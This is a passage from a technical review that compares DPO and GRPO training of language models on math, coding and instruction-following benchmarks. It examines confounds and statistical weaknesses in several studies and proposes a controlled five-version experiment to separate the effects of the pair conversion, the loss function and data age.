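| Before training | 47.4% (1.6) | 33.9% (0.6) | 23.7% (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% (1.6) | 36.4% (0.6) | 28.8% (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% (1.2) | 39.3% (0.4) | 35.1% (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% (1.1) | 39.4% (0.5) | 31.4% (4.3) |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7% (1.2) | 39.6% (0.5) | 32.9% (5.2) |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1% (1.3) | 38.8% (0.5) | 33.6% (5.1) |

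Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points on MATH-500, 3.2 on NuminaMath and 4.1 on AMC23. Both used the same loss and pair rule, so most of this gain probably comes from fresher answers. Some of it may come from the reference model, which stayed fixed in the offline run but was refreshed along with the generating model in the other DPO runs. The answers didn't have to be very fresh, since DPO did as well when the trainer copied its weights to the generating model every 100 updates as when it copied them after every update.

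When both methods used fresh answers, DPO was 0.6 points ahead of GRPO on MATH-500, 0.8 ahead on NuminaMath and 0.7 behind on AMC23. This comparison is a better test of the conversion than of the DPO loss, because the sigmoid factor stays at 1/2 when the trainer refreshes the reference at every step. GRPO differed mainly in using the other answers and in giving prompts different weights, the two things lost in converting to one random pair.

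The similar scores don't rule out a loss from the conversion. If the reported errors are right, the 95% interval for DPO's lead on MATH-500 runs from −2.9 to +4.1 points. The larger NuminaMath test gives a narrower interval, from −0.6 to +2.2, which makes a loss of several points unlikely.

The reported errors are hard to interpret. Lanchantin and colleagues say they come from 50 random seeds, meaning 50 sampled solutions to each test problem. A single pass through 500 problems has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so the average of 50 passes should have an error of at most 0.3 points, not 1.1 to 1.6. The reported values look more like the spread between single passes. If so, the averages are quite precise for these trained models, but they don't account for variation between training runs, and Lanchantin and colleagues report no repeated runs. Semi-online DPO scored 1.7 points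 higher on MATH-500 with $s = 100$ than with $s = 10$, even though its answers were older, so a difference of one or two points may be chance.

Other settings differed too. DPO used a $\beta$ of 0.1, while GRPO used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a fixed reference. Equal learning rates didn't guarantee steps of equal size, since GRPO's coefficient for an evenly split group of 8 was 40 times DPO's. Clipping the gradient to a maximum length of 1 would have removed some of this difference. Lanchantin and colleagues don't say how many answers they sampled per prompt for DPO, a number that affects the pair yield.

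These effects could cancel out. For example, the noise from using a single pair might lower the score by a point, while the extra weight on hard prompts might raise it by the same amount. Restoring the discarded answers with GroupDPO made no substantial difference, so the loss from discarding them was probably small. But these results all come from one starting model.

In the same study, DPO had a larger lead on chat prompts, where a reward model scored the answers and DPO used best-versus-worst pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were 83.1% for online DPO and 75.2% for GRPO. Discarding answers and exact scores evidently doesn't have to hurt performance, although DPO also had a different $\beta$ there.

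### Offline DPO ahead of GRPO on MATH

Verma and Ravindran found that even offline DPO could beat GRPO. They also tested a pipeline called G2D, which trains a model with GRPO for $K$ steps, builds pairs from that model's answers, and then trains a fresh copy of the original model on those pairs with DPO. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPU-hours (Qwen) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
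|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1% | – | 45.8% |
| Offline DPO | 56.2% | 2.2 | 47.1% |
| G2D, $K = 150$ | 62.4% | 3.8 | 46.4% |
| G2D, $K = 300$ | 59.2% | 7.0 | 47.4% |
| G2D, $K = 500$ | 58.5% | 10.4 | 49.4% |
| G2D, $K = 700$ | 56.4% | 14.5 | 49.2% |
| G2D, $K = 1{,}000$ | 57.6% | 20.8 | 47.9% |
| GRPO, 2 answers per prompt | 51.6% | 26.6 | 46.1% |
| GRPO, 4 answers per prompt | 53.2% | 52.2 | 47.5% |

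On the Qwen model, offline DPO beat GRPO by 4.6 points when GRPO used two answers per prompt and by 3.0 when it used four. The best G2D run was 10.8 and 9.2 points ahead, and took a seventh of the GPU time of the two-answer GRPO run. But these gaps don't show that pairs are better than GRPO's advantages, because the two methods had very different settings:

| Setting | Sampling and DPO training | GRPO |
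|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt | 8 | 2 or 4 |
| Length limit | 512 tokens (Qwen), 896 (Llama) | 384 tokens |
| Sampling temperature | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| When sampled | once, before DPO | at every step |

The length limit may be the most damaging. If a solution needed 450 tokens, GRPO cut it off before the final answer, the verifier scored it 0, and training made it less probable. The same solution from the Qwen model would have fit within DPO's limit and could have become a chosen answer. Verma and Ravindran suspect that the limit held GRPO back, but did not run GRPO with a longer one.

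Their other results suggest that the GRPO baseline was weak. After 1,000 steps, the two-answer GRPO model scored only 51.6% on MATH-500. A fresh copy of the original model scored higher, at 57.6%, after training on the $K = 1{,}000$ pairs, whose answers the GRPO model had written. On the training problems, 1,000 steps of GRPO raised the success rate only from 40.3% to 44.6%.

The GSM8K scores are consistent with the length explanation. Solutions there are usually shorter, and no other method beat GRPO's 91.5%. But the untrained Qwen model already scored 90.9%, which left little room for the methods to differ.

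On Llama, offline DPO and four-answer GRPO were only 0.4 points apart, and the best G2D run led GRPO by 1.9 points.

### Pair number and pair quality

The comparison between the DPO runs is better controlled than the comparison with GRPO. On Qwen, DPO on pairs from the model after 150 steps of GRPO gave 62.4%, compared with 56.2% for pairs from the original model. Both runs used the same loss and starting model, and nearly the same number of pairs (691 and 708), so the content of the pairs mattered in this set-up.

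Verma and Ravindran conclude that performance depends on how informative the pairs are, not how many there are. They measure informativeness partly by the "middle-band fraction", the share of mixed groups with 3 to 5 correct answers out of 8. Across the six values of $K$, including 0, they report a correlation of 0.366 between this fraction and accuracy on MATH-500.

Six points are too few to support this, since unrelated data would give a correlation at least as strong as the reported 0.366 nearly half the time. The printed values also give 0.49 rather than 0.366. Removing the run with $K = 150$ changes the correlation to −0.75, so among the other five points a higher middle-band fraction goes with lower accuracy.

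The fraction varied only from 32.8% to 36.3%. With about 700 mixed groups in each set, the sampling error is about 1.8 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Rollout entropy, the other measure of pair quality, also varied little, from 0.751 to 0.770.

The evidence on whether the number of pairs matters is just as weak. Verma and Ravindran removed 28 of the 708 pairs from the offline DPO set, and accuracy fell from 56.2% to 55.6%. Removing 4% of a dataset would rarely have a visible effect, even if the number of pairs mattered a lot. Training on half and on a quarter of the pairs would be a more useful test.

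One of their example pairs from the $K = 150$ set suggests another explanation for the gain there. The correct answer works through the problem about surplus chairs, while the rejected one stops before giving a final answer. DPO could learn from such pairs to finish within the limit as well as to reason correctly. How much this contributed is unclear without a count of such pairs in each set.

### DPO and GRPO with eight fresh answers

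*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-matched comparison, using tasks with several checks per answer, such as the tests for a program. One GRPO baseline, GRPO-All, scores an answer 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. The DPO baseline, DPO-Pareto, pairs two answers when the better one passes every check that the worse one passes and at least one more, and it averages the DPO loss over all such pairs.

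In the coding experiments, both methods sampled eight new answers per prompt and made one update per batch. Prompts without a valid pair still counted as zeros in DPO's average, as unanimous groups normally do in GRPO. Yamashita and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each baseline on held-out training problems, and this gave DPO-Pareto and GRPO-All the same rate in every coding setting.

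GRPO still averaged over the tokens in each answer, while DPO summed their log-probabilities. GRPO also had no KL penalty, while DPO had a fixed reference and a $\beta$ of 0.001. At this $\beta$, the log-ratio difference between two answers would have to reach 2,000 before the sigmoid factor fell to 0.12, so the factor probably stayed close to 1/2.

GRPO-All did slightly better than DPO-Pareto on coding. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model passed every test for 41.5% of the MBPP programming problems when trained with GRPO-All, and 39.7% when trained with DPO-Pareto. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 66.5% and 66.3%. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 2.3 points, so neither gap is clear. GRPO-All was also ahead by 1.9 points on the introductory problems in APPS, another programming dataset, and by 2.4 points on HumanEval after training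 on a third dataset, AceCode. Those results come from single runs, and the HumanEval gap is only four problems out of 164.

DPO-Pareto did better than GRPO-All on instruction following. In IFM5, each prompt has one to five constraints that a program can check, and DPO-Pareto met all of them 61.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% for GRPO-All. The standard deviations between runs were below 1 point, so the gap is probably real for this set-up. But DPO-Pareto also had more information, because it could learn from a pair in which neither answer met every constraint, while GRPO-All gave both answers a score of 0. Giving GRPO partial credit for the fraction of constraints met raised it to only 57.1%.

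For 0/1 scores, the most relevant result comes from POLPO-All, a variant of the paper's method, Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO). POLPO scores answers as DPO does, but maximizes the probability of a ranking of the whole group that agrees with every comparison from the checks. POLPO-All compares only answers that pass every test with answers that don't, so it uses the same labels as GRPO-All. With a single pair, its loss is the DPO loss.

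POLPO-All uses every answer in a mixed group. When the policy equals the reference, its update has the same direction as GRPO's, $\bar g_+ - \bar g_-$, and working through the ranking formula gives a prompt weight proportional to

$$\sum_{r=1}^{k}\frac{G-k}{G-k+r}$$

In POLPO, groups with 1, 2 and 4 correct answers out of 8 have weights of 0.88, 1.61 and 2.54. A group with 4 correct answers counts 2.9 times as much as a group with 1, compared with 1.5 times in GRPO. The two methods still had similar results on MBPP. With the smaller model, POLPO-All scored 39.9% and GRPO-All scored 41.5%. With the larger model, they scored 66.4% and 66.5%.

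A toy experiment gave a similar result. A small policy had to fill in three branches of a program that prints "Fizz", "Buzz" or "FizzBuzz" for the right numbers, and each program was tested on 60 inputs. When the number of possible programs was small enough for the policy to find correct ones, POLPO-All closely matched GRPO-All. In the largest version, where a random program had about a 1 in 2.8 million chance of being correct, neither method reached a 90% success rate within 512,000 samples. POLPO with comparisons between partly correct programs reached that rate in about 100,000 samples, so the choice of labels mattered far more than the choice between these two losses.

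Implementation details can also produce a large gap. Yamashita and colleagues put the answer weights from POLPO's first update into GRPO and called the variant GRPO-Pareto. Because $\beta$ is so small, POLPO's own weights should change slowly during training, so the two methods probably weighted answers similarly. On MBPP with the smaller model, POLPO scored 44.7% and GRPO-Pareto only 40.5%. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that the improvement seems to need POLPO's ranking likelihood. But POLPO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high, and the two methods treated answer length differently. Either difference could explain much of the 4-point gap, which is larger than any gap between DPO-Pareto and GRPO-All in the coding experiments.

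### Old answers with the GRPO loss

The 5-point gain from fresh answers in the Lanchantin experiment was measured with DPO, and GRPO may respond differently to old data. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with online GRPO and with a version that sampled 64 times as many answers once every 64 steps. Both versions used the same total number of answers, but the second did significantly worse.

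DPO, by contrast, lost nothing with 100 updates between weight copies. The two studies used different models and training problems, so the comparison isn't conclusive. A plausible reason for the difference is that GRPO clips individual tokens and DPO doesn't. As the policy moves away from the model that wrote the answers, more tokens pass GRPO's clipping limits and stop contributing to the update.

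Liu and colleagues instead compared each token's probability with its probability under a recent copy of the policy. They also widened the clipping range and clipped the resulting ratios before computing the loss. Refreshing the copy every 12 to 24 steps closed the gap within 1,000 steps. After 1,600 steps, the modified version with old answers and ordinary online GRPO both scored 59.3% on MATH-500. How much old data reduces performance therefore depends on the loss function, so we can't simply subtract an estimate of that reduction under DPO from a gap between offline DPO and GRPO.

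### The comparisons side by side

The next table shows the main results. It uses GRPO with four answers per prompt for Verma and Ravindran, and GRPO-All and DPO-Pareto for Yamashita and colleagues. MulDimIF is another instruction-following test, and MathIF requires a correct mathematical answer that also meets every constraint.

| Study and DPO version | Test | DPO | GRPO | Gap | Main differences besides the loss |
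|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, offline | MATH-500 | 53.7% | 58.1% | −4.4 | Age, answers used, KL |
| Same, online | MATH-500 | 58.7% | 58.1% | +0.6 | Answers used, prompt weight, KL, step size |
| Verma and Ravindran, Qwen, offline | MATH-500 | 56.2% | 53.2% | +3.0 | Age, length limit, group size, temperature, learning rate |
| Same, pairs after 150 GRPO steps | MATH-500 | 62.4% | 53.2% | +9.2 | Same, plus GRPO warm-up |
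| Same, Llama, offline | MATH-500 | 47.1% | 47.5% | −0.4 | Same as Qwen, offline |
| Yamashita and colleagues, 0.6B, online | MBPP | 39.7% | 41.5% | −1.7 | Labels, answer length, reference |
| Same, 4B, online | MBPP | 66.3% | 66.5% | −0.3 | Same |
| Same, 1.5B, online | APPS | 21.7% | 23.6% | −1.9 | Same |
| Same, 1.5B, online | HumanEval | 75.6% | 78.0% | −2.4 | Same |
| Same, 4B | IFM5 | 61.0% | 56.4% | +4.6 | Same |
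| Same, 4B | MulDimIF | 89.0% | 88.3% | +0.7 | Same |
| Same, 0.6B | MathIF | 31.9% | 22.6% | +9.3 | Same |

The gaps of more than 4 points all come from comparisons where the data differed in age, the methods had very different sampling settings, or DPO had more detailed labels. In the mathematics and coding comparisons where both methods used fresh answers, the gaps were between +0.6 and −2.4 points. These gaps combine the effects of the conversion, the loss function and the remaining differences in settings, and none is clearly distinguishable from the variation between runs.

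On MathIF, GRPO reached 30.7% when its score was the fraction of constraints met. This partial credit cut DPO's lead from 9.3 points to 1.2, so most of the original gap came from the labels.

Verma and Ravindran report that Tu and colleagues (2025) also matched GRPO on mathematical reasoning by running several rounds of DPO on pairs labelled by a verifier. This fits the strong results of semi-online DPO, although the matching scores could again result from effects that cancel out.

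### An experiment to isolate the conversion

Separating the causes requires several versions of each method, trained on the same scored groups. Suppose the trainer samples 8 answers per prompt and runs these five versions:

| Version | Answers used from a mixed group | Prompt weight at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the full group | 8 | $s$ |
| GRPO on one random pair | 2 | constant |
| DPO on one random pair | 2 | constant |
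| DPO on all pairs, averaged | 8 | constant |
| DPO on all pairs, weighted as in GRPO | 8 | $s$ |

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The single-pair GRPO version calculates its advantages from the pair alone, so the correct answer gets +1 and the incorrect one −1. It chooses its pair from a group of 8, so it gets a mixed pair much more often than *It Takes Two*, which samples only two answers per prompt.

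All five versions should use the same prompts, temperature, length limit and answer filters. They should also treat answer length in the same way and count unanimous groups as zeros in the batch average. The differences between their final accuracies then have specific meanings:

| Difference in accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs minus DPO on one pair | Cost of discarding answers |
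| Weighted DPO minus unweighted DPO, both on all pairs | Effect of losing GRPO's prompt weights |
| Weighted DPO on all pairs minus DPO on one pair | Both conversion losses, measured with DPO |
| Full-group GRPO minus single-pair GRPO | The same two losses, measured with GRPO |
| Single-pair GRPO minus single-pair DPO | Effect of the loss function on one pair |
| Full-group GRPO minus weighted DPO on all pairs | Effect of the loss function on full groups |
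| Any version on fresh data minus the same version on frozen data | Effect of the data's age |

The design gives two estimates of the effect of the conversion and two of the effect of the loss function. If the two estimates for the conversion differ by more than the noise, its effect depends on the loss function. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of discarding the size of the score difference. That would need another version with a finite target, such as a squared loss on the same pairs.

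Every version should run once on frozen groups sampled from the starting model and once on fresh groups. The frozen set should contain as many groups as the fresh run uses, with each group used once. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the age of the samples with the effect of repeating a small dataset. Only the frozen runs can use the same groups for every version throughout training, because in the fresh runs the models begin to write different answers after the first update.

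*DeepSeekMath* allows several GRPO updates on the same answers, and *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the advantage then describes an older policy. On a completely frozen set, it always describes the starting model. *SPOGW* (2025) offers a compromise called iterative offline GRPO, which alternates between collecting a dataset and updating the policy on it. For this experiment, it would be best to do the frozen GRPO runs once with standard clipping and once with the comparison from *Humanline*, because the runs with standard clipping might mainly measure how soon clipping stops the updates.

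The fresh runs allow a check, because DPO and GRPO can be set up to make the same update. Suppose the DPO trainer refreshes the reference at every step, divides its loss by $\beta$ and uses $2s$ as the prompt weight in the weighted version, while GRPO has no KL penalty and makes one update per batch. On the same pair, both single-pair versions then make the update $\frac12(g_+ - g_-)$, where $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the log-probability gradients of the correct and the incorrect answer. On the same full group, GRPO and weighted all-pairs DPO both make the update $s(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$.

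Any lasting gap within these matched versions would have to come from chance or an implementation mistake. A real effect of the loss function could appear only in the frozen runs, or in fresh runs with a fixed reference.

The main obstacle is the number of runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 4 runs of each version, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 16. At 16 runs each, testing five versions on both frozen and fresh data would require 160 runs, although using identical frozen groups might reduce the noise in half of them. Using a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters would reduce the compute needed. Storing the frozen groups with all their scores would also let other researchers add a new loss to the comparison without sampling again.
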